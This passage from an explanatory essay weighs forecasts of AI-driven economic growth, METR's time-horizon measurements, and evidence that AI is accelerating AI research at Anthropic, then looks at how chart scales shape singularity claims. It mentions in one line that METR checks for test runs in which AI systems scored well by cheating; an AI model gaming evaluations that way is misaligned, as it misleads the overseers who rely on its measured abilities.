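They agree on more than one might expect from these numbers. Clancy accepts that AI could restart the feedback between output and ideas and will probably raise growth. Besiroglu accepts that explosive growth most likely requires automation to accelerate or become complete. They mainly disagree about how quickly AI would take over the tasks that people still do.

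The table shows why this matters. It uses the formula with retraining and assumes that three-quarters of all tasks become free while people permanently keep the rest. The percentages are the average growth from automation alone.

| Time the change takes | σ = 0.5 (output rises 16-fold) | σ = 0.3 (output rises 7-fold) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 32% a year | 22% a year |
| 30 years | 9.7% a year | 6.8% a year |
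| 100 years | 2.8% a year | 2.0% a year |

Growth could therefore be explosive for a while even if people still had to do a quarter of all tasks, as Besiroglu argues. But Clancy is also right that the same automation, spread over a century, would look like ordinary growth.

Besiroglu expects most of the change to take a few decades. Earlier machines each automated a small part of production and forced companies to reorganise the rest, whereas a general AI system could take over many tasks at once. Any task that still held up production would become expensive, so investors would pay to automate it. Clancy replies that investors have always had this incentive and that growth stayed at 2% anyway. He expects "a billion little bottlenecks", each minor by itself. Past technologies support him on timing. The first commercial power station opened in 1882, but steam remained the main source of mechanical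 power in the US economy until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*

Physical processes are one bottleneck. Crops need time to grow, diseases take time to progress, and engineers have to build and test a rocket to learn why it fails. Besiroglu answers that a richer economy could launch a hundred designs at once instead of one a year, plan better experiments and replace some of them with simulations. This would help more when researchers are choosing among many designs than when results take years to appear. For example, a trial measuring five-year survival takes five years however many patients join.

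Regulation is another constraint. New drugs need clinical trials, buildings need planning permission, and doctors, lawyers and plumbers need licences. Besiroglu doubts that governments could hold AI back for long, because the cost of training a given model was falling by about 60% a year. At that rate, a $100 million training run would cost about $10,000 after ten years. He also expects the possible profits to create strong pressure to remove or evade the rules. His cost argument applies to limits on developing AI, but much less to rules on drugs, buildings and professions, which governments can enforce however cheap AI becomes.

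Finally, Clancy distrusts economic models that predict growth far outside the data they were built to explain. Besiroglu thinks the agreement among several models, together with past accelerations, deserves more weight than Clancy gives it. By the end he considered any probability between 25% and 75% reasonable.

Later surveys found the same split on a larger scale. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public about US growth. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% a year. The experts expected about 4% if AI surpassed people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. They disagreed mainly about the economic effects of very capable AI, much less about how soon it would arrive. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most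 of this disagreement to weak links.

Economists gave that rapid scenario a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that even the AI experts expected growth of only 5.3% by 2050 in that scenario.

### Nordhaus's tests and the figures for 2026

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus proposed checking which side is right by looking for signs that information technology is about to push growth towards a singularity. If it were, productivity growth should be rising, capital should be taking a growing share of income, and people should be spending a growing share of their money on information technology, among other signs. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near.

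Newer US figures are mixed. Output per hour worked rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports figures from the same agency showing that productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. However, much of the period since 2019 came before AI systems were in wide use.

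The evidence on capital's share of income meets its test more clearly. Labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947. In Jones and Tonetti's model, capital's share rises to 100% if machines eventually take over every task and falls towards zero if some tasks always need people. A falling labour share fits the explosive case, but it could also have other causes, such as companies gaining the power to charge higher prices.

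By contrast, the IT industry's share of US output has stayed below 5% since the mid-1980s, according to Jones's figures, because computing prices fell about as fast as use grew. Weak links would produce this stable, low share.

Total US output is growing quickly, but nowhere near explosively. Gross domestic product (GDP) rose at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. The third-quarter rate is equivalent to 1.1% growth over three months, compared with 6.8% for an economy growing by 30% a year.

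A single quarter is also a poor guide. Growth was only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Growth in the third quarter of 2026 was first estimated at 3.4%, and *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (The Rio Times, 2026) attributes the revision to 4.3% largely to revised software prices.

AI probably contributed to the fast quarter, but partly because companies were spending money on it. *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (dpa-AFX, 2026) quotes Michael Pearce of the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, who linked the growth to a "rampant AI boom". Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the AI inside makes anyone more productive. Productivity over several years is therefore a better test than GDP during a construction boom.

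### A faster but steady rate

Output could also speed up and then settle at a constant, higher growth rate. Most models allow this only if opposing forces balance.

In Clancy's version of the Aghion, Jones and Jones model, each task gets 1% harder every year when the economy grows by 2%. At 10% growth, ideas would be used up five times as fast, so each task would get about 5% harder every year. To keep growth at 10%, machines would have to take over about 5% of the remaining tasks each year. Growth would keep accelerating if they took over more and slow if they took over fewer. Some tasks would also always have to remain unautomated, because complete automation would bring back the explosive case.

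Jones and Tonetti's model can settle too. They combine all the feedback between ideas, automation and output into a single number, Φ. If Φ is below 1, growth in income per person approaches:

Φn/(1 − Φ)

Here n is the population growth rate. If AI continues the historical pattern, Φ is 0.95, and population growth of 1% a year eventually produces economic growth of 19% a year. Reaching that rate would take a very long time, since the economy is still growing by only 2.5% a year in 2075. The final rate is also very sensitive to Φ. It falls to 9% if Φ is 0.90, and growth becomes explosive if Φ is above 1. If the population stops growing, as the UN expects the world population to do in the 2080s, the formula gives a final growth rate of zero.

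Erdil and Besiroglu's model in which technology never improves produces steady growth more easily. Its growth rate depends only on the saving rate and the cost of an AI worker, so growth is steady if those stay constant. But that would require AI workers to stop getting cheaper and the supply of energy and materials to keep up with their growing number.

Construction time could keep growth at a steady rate without any such balance, much as a minimum generation time does in Ord's account of AI research. If robots, factories and power stations needed at least a year to build as much capacity as they already had, physical output could double at most once a year in the long run, however good the software became. Output would grow at that constant rate if investment, energy and materials kept up, and more slowly if any of them fell short.

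## Is AI progress now exponential, faster or slowing?

Economic statistics may show an AI acceleration only years after it begins, so researchers also measure what AI systems can do. By those measures, progress has been at least exponential since 2019 and is not slowing. Most of the evidence suggests that the growth rate rose after late 2024, when companies introduced reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the rate seems to have risen again since late 2025. Nobody has yet shown that the rate keeps rising. If it stays at its new level, progress will still be exponential, but faster than before.

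### How to measure a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon in March 2025. It now uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

- METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the other tasks it estimates the time.
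- An AI system attempts each task six times. METR's staff check for runs in which it scored well by cheating.
- METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success for each length of task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that chance is one-half.

The curve is:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs to do the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the system succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The curve is S-shaped, but it relates success to task length and doesn't show whether progress levels off over time.

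A two-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the system usually finishes them several times faster. The people METR compares it with are new to the project, as a freelancer would be, so someone who already knows the code might need much less time. Results vary a lot even among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in METR's first measurement. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

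### From seven months to four

In METR's first results, the time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR updated its task set and increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The table shows the doubling times METR calculated from each task set, with confidence intervals where it gave them.

| Models released since | Original tasks | Updated tasks |
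|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Doubling every 196 days multiplies the time horizon by 3.6 a year. Doubling every 131 days multiplies it by 6.9, and every 89 days by about 17.

In both columns, the doubling time gets shorter as the starting year gets later, as it would if progress were accelerating. But the fall from seven months to about four has two causes. Leaving out models from before 2023 shortens the doubling time from 196 days to 165, and the new tasks shorten it by another 34 days. With the new tasks, the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 were 35% and 57% shorter than before, while GPT-5's was 55% longer. METR considers the updated set an improvement but acknowledges that the trend depends somewhat on the choice of tasks. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long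 tasks.

The newsletter Understanding AI lists METR's estimates for several well-known models. The last column shows the average doubling time between each model and the one above it.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 30 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 4 months |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 4 months |
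| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

Doubling times have become shorter since o1, but they were nearly as short between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The doubling time since GPT-5 is also very uncertain because it depends on the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6. METR first estimated that horizon at about 14.5 hours, then reduced it to 12 in March 2026 after correcting a statistical mistake, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The plausible range was 5 to 61 hours, so the doubling time could be anywhere from six weeks to eight months. At an 80% success rate, the model's time horizon was only 1.5 hours.

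METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. That comparison only covered models released up to March 2025, so it cannot show whether growth has since become superexponential. METR did not adopt a logistic curve because it saw no slowdown, and until growth slows, small changes in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

### Models outgrow the tasks

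By February 2026, AI systems could do most of the tasks in the updated set, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. By August, it had not added any later models.

Estimating a model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, requires tasks that it fails. If a model succeeds at nearly everything, its time horizon is longer than the longest tasks, and the estimate depends on a handful of failures. The best-known measure of AI progress therefore cannot show whether the trend sped up, held steady or slowed after the spring of 2026.

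METR is designing longer tasks and has tried other measures. One, reported by The Decoder, is an "expenditure horizon", which concerns the point at which an AI agent becomes more expensive than a person. Employers may find it more useful than a time horizon, but it is too new to show a trend.

### An S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data supported a slowdown at least as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 leading models released up to November 2025. The curve rises fastest at its midpoint, 6 June 2025, and slows after that.

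At its midpoint, a logistic curve is at half its ceiling. On METR's original tasks, OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a time horizon of 94 minutes and xAI's Grok 4, from July, had one of 109 minutes, so the ceiling must have been a little over three hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as the last model in the fit, had an estimated time horizon of 4.8 hours on those tasks. That estimate was too uncertain to rule out the ceiling, but Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded the ceiling within months, reaching 12 hours. Part of the increase came from the new tasks, but they had raised GPT-5's time horizon by only 55%, and raising the ceiling by the same percentage would put it at about five hours.

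The curve from Ge and colleagues had looked so good partly because they fitted it by minimising the squared error in minutes, whereas METR works with the logarithm of the time horizon. Measured in minutes, a tenfold error on GPT-3.5, whose time horizon was only half a minute, counts far less than a 10% error on a model with a three-hour time horizon. The shape of the curve therefore depended mostly on a few models from 2025. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because METR did not fit its curve to minimise that error.

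They also proposed a more interesting model, in which AI progress is a product of S-curves:

h = γ₁B(1 + γ₂R)

B is the ability of the basic model, and R is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models without it. Both follow S-curves over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Suppose two young technologies each double a system's ability every year, so that together they quadruple it. When the first levels off, ability only doubles each year, and when the second does too, growth stops until a new technology renews it.

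The fitted midpoints were November 2024 for basic models and June 2026 for reasoning. Each part can at most double after its midpoint, so without another breakthrough the time horizon could rise less than fourfold from June 2026. This forecast stayed close to METR's seven-month doubling trend until July 2026, when that trend, extended from the last model in the data, would have reached about six and a half hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached nearly twice that level in February 2026. Even if we raise both forecasts by 55% to account for the new tasks, the model was five months ahead of them.

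Some evidence also suggests that basic ability did not level off. An earlier study, *Think Fast*, measured how well models do without writing out their reasoning. A follow-up, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, puts the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under that restriction at probably 15 to 40 minutes. If so, this ability has been improving significantly faster since the earlier study. The estimate is rough and uses different tasks from METR's.

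Ge and colleagues presented their model as an alternative to continued exponential growth and considered both plausible. Their numbers were wrong, but their general point may still be right. If progress depends on a series of breakthroughs, extending a curve fitted to past progress means assuming that more breakthroughs will come.

### Two straight lines

The research organisation Epoch AI also found that reasoning models changed the trend. It used four measures, including the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score, and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which follows a straight line if the time horizon grows exponentially. It found strong evidence in three of the four measures that progress had sped up since 2023.

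Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fitted these three measures best. Reasoning models began with a sudden jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. This acceleration is a shift from one steady growth rate to a higher one, like those Hanson found in economic history, rather than the continuous acceleration of hyperbolic growth.

A later jump is harder to interpret because it began with a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. Todd considered several explanations in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times larger. Training an unusually large model can bring progress forward, but a company cannot keep increasing model size so quickly. AI might also have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive, but Todd thought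 this less likely.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR later investigated that possibility from inside the company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes work between 12 August and 29 October. Anthropic gave METR's staff data on training, computing power and benchmark scores, including scores for three new models it had not released. METR's staff also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees.

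Anthropic's models' scores on the company's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR combined this with other evidence and judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

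METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train AI did not cause the speed-up. It estimated that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. If the pace has doubled, other causes would have raised it by only about a fifth. Those other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

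Most of AI's contribution was still assistance to human researchers. METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. But its role was growing. By August, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

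METR also looked for shortages of data, computing power or ideas that could stop progress within 12 months and found no evidence of a significant one. It was not confident in this result, because its view had changed several times as it received more information.

Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public must rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research but found it hard to say by how much.

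### Is it really twice as fast?

Almost every version of METR's analysis gave a similar result, regardless of statistical method, benchmarks or models. But Ord argues that the figure could be closer to 1.4. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. If that jump is treated separately, the remaining trend is less steep.

This may not conflict with METR's finding about computing power. Training compute could have grown no faster than before on average, but in one large step instead of several small ones. Later models are a better test because a one-off jump would not speed up the progress that follows it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that the public models alone could show a single step at Mythos and otherwise little change in pace. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out, and notes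 that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

According to Rodriguez, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave a different reply to Ord, saying that the benchmark trend was the main evidence METR could publish but not the main basis for its conclusion. That may be true, but outsiders cannot judge evidence that Anthropic has removed. The public data allow a partial check of METR's result. Rodriguez says Tadepalli analysed those data expecting to cast doubt on the result and came away convinced.

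METR lists reasons why its estimate of the acceleration may be too high or too low. It may be too high because the benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can grade, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It may be too low because some growth rates seem to have risen further recently and because benchmark scores sometimes miss real gains. For example, progress on mathematics benchmarks has not sped up much, even though AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems.

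If the pace stays at twice its former level, Anthropic's progress is still exponential, with half the previous doubling time. A self-reinforcing loop would keep shortening the doubling time. METR considers such a loop a significant risk, but a single change of slope cannot confirm one.

The exact figure matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at double the earlier pace. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold also requires AI to be a plausible cause of the speed-up. In August Anthropic reported a speed-up of less than two, and Rodriguez says that METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold by July. The confidence interval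 is 1.5 to 2.8, so the benchmarks alone cannot show whether the speed-up is above or below two. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since stated in its stock market filing that it has crossed the threshold, partly because of what it expects from its next models.

### Twelve times as productive, twice the progress

The speed-up in Anthropic's research is much smaller than the gains its staff report. Employees who used its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A few months earlier, they had reported half that multiple with Claude Mythos 5. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced about eight times as much code per day as before they had AI tools. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that this figure almost certainly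 overstates the productivity gain, because it counts the quantity of code, not its quality.

These figures can be consistent if AI helps with only part of the work. If it makes 55% of research 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, research as a whole becomes twice as fast.

They are harder to reconcile with some of the estimates behind predictions of an intelligence explosion. In the standard model with Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40, an effective research workforce 12 times as large would make progress 32 times as fast. Either staff greatly overestimate their productivity, or extra labour helps much less than this value of λ implies. Some of the gains may also be too recent to show in finished models.

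### Do the companies' results conflict?

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had kept rising at a constant rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. A new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company put down to extra computing power and investment.

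This doesn't contradict METR's findings, because Google DeepMind and Anthropic could have progressed differently. If Anthropic was slow between 2023 and 2025, part of its later speed-up was catching up, and a company that had no need to catch up would have progressed at a steadier rate. The two analyses also used different indices, and Google DeepMind measured its own progress, while METR made its own assessment of Anthropic's. But the results do rule out the idea that a company's research automatically doubles in pace when AI writes most of its code.

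The conflict within Google DeepMind is harder to reconcile. The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains in an interview published on 29 November. AI's contribution may have grown quickly after the October report, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant that AI now does much of the work needed to keep up the old pace. In the second case, AI would be replacing human effort or making up for new ideas getting harder to find, without accelerating progress, as automation did in Clancy's account of economic growth.

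*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October OpenAI's agents could do 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These numbers show that AI can take over more of the work, but they don't show how much faster OpenAI's models improve, because a laboratory that doubles the share of tasks it automates may still have to wait for the same experiments.

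### Benchmarks and real work

The writer Nathan Witkin criticises METR's tasks as unrealistic. In November 2026 the technologist Ramez Naam also stressed the gap between time horizons on benchmarks and what AI can do in real work.

METR accepts much of this criticism. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear goals that a computer can check, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that are hard to score. AI systems did worse on its messier tasks, and their performance fell substantially when people judged the whole result rather than using automatic tests. METR's *Notes* describes a study in which the people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the code changes that recent AI agents had written and that had passed a popular benchmark's tests.

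OpenAI's figures roughly indicate the size of the gap. A 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks corresponds to a time horizon of about three hours on OpenAI's own research. GPT-5 reached that level on METR's tasks in August 2025, 14 months earlier. The comparison is loose, because OpenAI chose its tasks differently and its staff know their own systems better than METR's contractors know theirs. But it suggests that anyone who assumes benchmark time horizons apply to real work could be more than a year too early.

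Even if critics are right that benchmarks overstate AI's time horizon in real work, the measured growth rate could still be correct. If the time horizon in real work were always a quarter of the one on benchmarks, both would double equally fast. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels. The benchmark growth rate would be too high for real work if companies improved their models mainly on tasks that are easy to grade, because the gap would then keep widening.

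Direct measurements of real work have not yet settled this question. In an early trial by METR, AI tools from early 2025 made experienced software developers slower. A follow-up suggested that newer tools made developers faster, but some refused to take part or left out tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work. Others ran several AI agents at once, so the time spent on each task no longer had a clear meaning. METR now considers this kind of trial unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than measured.

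## What do logarithmic and redefined axes show, and what do they hide?

Ge and colleagues saw a slowdown where METR saw exponential growth, partly because they measured errors in minutes and METR used a logarithmic scale. The choice of scale affects nearly every chart of technological change. Some scales make a real change in growth easier to see, but others can make any year look like a turning point.

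A logarithmic axis keeps a trend readable over many doublings. AI time horizons rose from 30 seconds to 12 hours in about four years. On an ordinary axis 14 centimetres tall, the first value would be a tenth of a millimetre above zero. On a logarithmic axis of the same height, each doubling takes up about 1.3 centimetres.

A logarithmic axis also shows a change in the percentage growth rate as a bend, sometimes long before the change is visible on an ordinary axis. World population rose by about 670 million in the 1960s, 760 million in the 1970s and 880 million in the 1980s, so the line on an ordinary axis kept getting steeper. On a logarithmic axis, the line was already getting slightly less steep because the percentage growth rate was falling.

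The drawback of a logarithmic axis is that large differences look small. On a 12-centimetre axis that covers a millionfold range, a forecast of double the actual value appears only six millimetres too high.

### An exponential has no knee

In the 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil describes exponential growth as almost unnoticeable until the "knee of the curve", after which it becomes explosive. An exponential seems to have such a bend on a linear axis, but the bend's position depends on where the chart ends.

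Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. On a linear chart of the first ten years, which goes up to 1,024, the curve stays in the bottom tenth until year 6.7 and then seems to take off. On a chart of the first 20 years, it seems to take off at year 16.7, and the whole first decade looks flat. The apparent bend always comes 3.3 doublings before the right-hand edge, because 3.3 doublings make a tenfold increase. If someone redraws the chart every year, growth will therefore always seem to have only just taken off.

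An exponential curve seems to bend upward on a linear axis, but it is a straight line on a logarithmic one. It has a constant doubling time and no special date when growth takes off.

### Counting down to the present

Kurzweil's "Countdown to Singularity" chart can also make the present look special. It plots major events in biological and technological evolution on two logarithmic axes, with the time before the present on the horizontal axis and the time until the next event on the vertical axis. The points lie close to a straight line, and the gaps between events get shorter toward the present.

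On a logarithmic time axis, equal steps go from 1,000 years ago to 100, 10 and 1, then to about five weeks ago, and never reach the present. If the gaps between events keep shrinking in proportion to the time left before the chart's reference date, infinitely many events fit before that date.

In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, Kevin Kelly noted that Kurzweil's line stopped about 30 years before the present. When the blogger Kevin Drum extended it, the chart seemed to put the singularity at that moment. Kelly argued that the singularity is an illusion that moves with the observer. He said Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then, and so could people when radio was invented or the first cities appeared.

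Kelly is right that such an axis singles out the date from which it counts, but his argument confuses exponentials with hyperbolas. An exponential has no knee, so it looks steep wherever an ordinary chart ends. A straight line on the Countdown chart represents a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a particular date, and we can test whether that date is real by moving the reference year.

Suppose milestones came 1,000, 500 and 250 years before 2029, so that each gap was half the time left. Counting back from 1800, Franklin would have placed the last two 271 and 21 years earlier, 250 years apart. A straight line would have required a gap of only about 135 years, so his line would have bent, a sign that the events were not converging on 1800. It would have stayed straight only if he had added recent inventions that seemed important at the time. Critics suspect that today's lists of milestones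 have the same bias toward recent events.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He accepted extending a straight line only if time is on a linear axis, the quantity is on a logarithmic one, and there are technologies that can keep the growth going. He said his chart showed only that change had accelerated.

Kurzweil is right that the chart can't be extended into the future, because it has no place for future dates. This also means that the chart, though called a countdown, can't show the event at the end of the countdown.

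He also denied that he meant infinite growth. He meant a boundary that is hard to see past, like the event horizon of a black hole. Smooth growth can still transform society once it reaches a high enough level. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 to 80,000 nodes in three years, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later the internet grew just as fast, from 10 million nodes to 80 million. The two periods look identical on a logarithmic axis, but the second had far greater consequences.

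This is a good answer to Kelly, but it makes the date of the singularity depend on how much technology it takes to transform society, which the shape of the curve cannot show.

### Why the reference year matters

Scott Alexander's chart of economic history has a similar horizontal axis. It plots the world economy's doubling time against years before 2020, again on two logarithmic scales. The points follow a line towards the early 21st century until about 1960, and then doubling times stop falling. Alexander described 2020 as a random choice, made to keep negative numbers off the axis.

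A critic redrew the chart with 2050 and 2100 as reference years. The most recent points moved closer together, and a straight line could pass through nearly all of them. The table shows why, for a chart covering the years 1000 to 2010. Its last column shows how far doubling times would have fallen if growth had followed a hyperbola that reached infinity in the reference year.

| Reference year | Share of the chart's width for 1960–2010 | Expected fall in doubling time, 1960–2010 |
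|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 39% | 83% |
| 2050 | 25% | 56% |
| 2100 | 18% | 36% |

On an ordinary time axis, those 50 years would take up only 5% of the width.

If we choose 2020 as the reference year and expect the points to fall on a straight line, we are therefore assuming a singularity in 2020. Growth since 1960 looks like a dramatic break from that assumption, but like a modest shortfall if we assume a singularity in 2100 instead. Whichever year we choose, doubling times did not fall. The latest doubling of the world economy took 19 years, compared with about 15 at the growth rate of the 1950s and 1960s.

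Alexander also had a version of the chart by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that avoids this problem. It has the size of the economy on the horizontal axis, so it needs no reference year, and it shows the same pattern. Roodman avoided the problem by estimating the date of infinite output from the data instead of choosing it in advance.

### One chess program on four scales

The vertical axis involves choices too. Researchers often measure chess programs in Elo points, which are a logarithm of playing strength. A player twice as strong as another has 2 to 1 odds of winning, and each doubling of strength adds about 120 points. The table, which ignores draws, follows an imaginary program that doubles in strength every year and plays an opponent that never improves.

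| Year | Relative strength | Elo lead | Chance of winning | Average games per loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 120 | 67% | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 241 | 80% | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 361 | 89% | 9 |
| 4 | 16 | 482 | 94% | 17 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,204 | 99.9% | 1,025 |

The program's progress is exponential when measured by strength and linear when measured in Elo points, while its chance of winning levels off. Ord points out that the shape of progress on general measures of AI also depends on the scale, and researchers rarely discuss which scale is the most natural.

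Exponential curves are especially unsuitable for percentages, which cannot go above 100. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* criticises Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, for fitting them to benchmark scores. One of his curves, for a test that compares AI with human experts, stood at 87% in early March and doubled every 237 days, so it would have passed 100% about seven weeks later.

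The essay is right that such a curve cannot last, but wrong to treat flattening percentage scores as evidence that AI itself is slowing. The chess program's chance of winning flattens too, even though its strength keeps doubling. The essay counts the latest gain on the expert test, 12 percentage points (from 71% to 83%), as a slowdown because earlier gains were larger. But the odds of success doubled, from about 2.4 to 4.9. Gains in percentage points may be shrinking only because scores are nearing 100%. The doubled odds don't prove that progress was exponential, however, since odds are also just one possible scale.

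### What survives a change of scale

Whether growth is superexponential depends on the measure. If the chess program's strength had doubled once by year 1, four times by year 2 and nine times by year 3, its strength would be growing superexponentially. But its Elo lead would be 120, 482 and 1,084 points, growing with the square of time, which is slower than exponential growth in the long run. People who disagree about whether AI progress is superexponential may be describing the same progress on different scales.

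Ord shows that a singularity is much less sensitive to the choice of measure. If a quantity grows without limit before a certain date, so does its logarithm. The hyperbola in the earlier table of three curves passes a million about a minute before year 2. Its base-10 logarithm is only 6 at that point, but the logarithm also passes every finite level before year 2. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. If one of two similar measures has a singularity, the other has one on the same date.

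Strength differs from the chance of winning in this sense because only strength has no upper limit. If the program never lost, its strength and its average number of games per loss would both be infinite. Its chance of winning would be 100%, which is not extraordinary against a single weak opponent.

Ord gives the example of the average time a machine works before it fails, which can rise to infinity at a definite date if reliability reaches 100% on that date. Physicists met a comparable problem in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, whose equations broke down at the event horizon. They took decades to establish that the choice of coordinates caused the breakdown.

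METR's time horizon could also reach infinity if a system succeeded at tasks of any length, but only tasks of the kind in the benchmark. That system might still be bad at learning from experience or having original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems with less computing power. Ord also doubts that such a measure would be a sign of ever-faster self-improvement, because it describes how long a task takes a person, not how quickly AI works. So even a correct forecast of the year when the time horizon becomes infinite would not be a forecast of infinite intelligence.

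### Replacing calendar time

A chart can also replace calendar time with another variable. This can make a comparison easier, but the chart no longer shows when things will happen.

Charts of AI ability often have computing power, or compute, on the horizontal axis. Suppose a score rises by five points for every tenfold increase in compute. The score will rise by 2.5 points a year if compute grows tenfold every two years, but by only one point a year if the same increase takes five years. The chart looks the same in both cases. It can help a planner work out what a larger computing budget would buy, or compare two methods that use the same budget, but a forecast also needs a separate estimate of how fast compute will grow. A single line through models from different years can also make improvements from better software look like the result of more compute.

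Counting doublings lets readers compare processes that run at very different speeds. The horizontal axis numbers the doublings, and the vertical axis shows how long each took. A level line means exponential growth, and a falling line means superexponential growth, whether the quantity doubles every 20 years or every four months. This is a direct test for acceleration, but the graph leaves out the starting level and the date, so a reader cannot see when the quantity will become large enough to matter.

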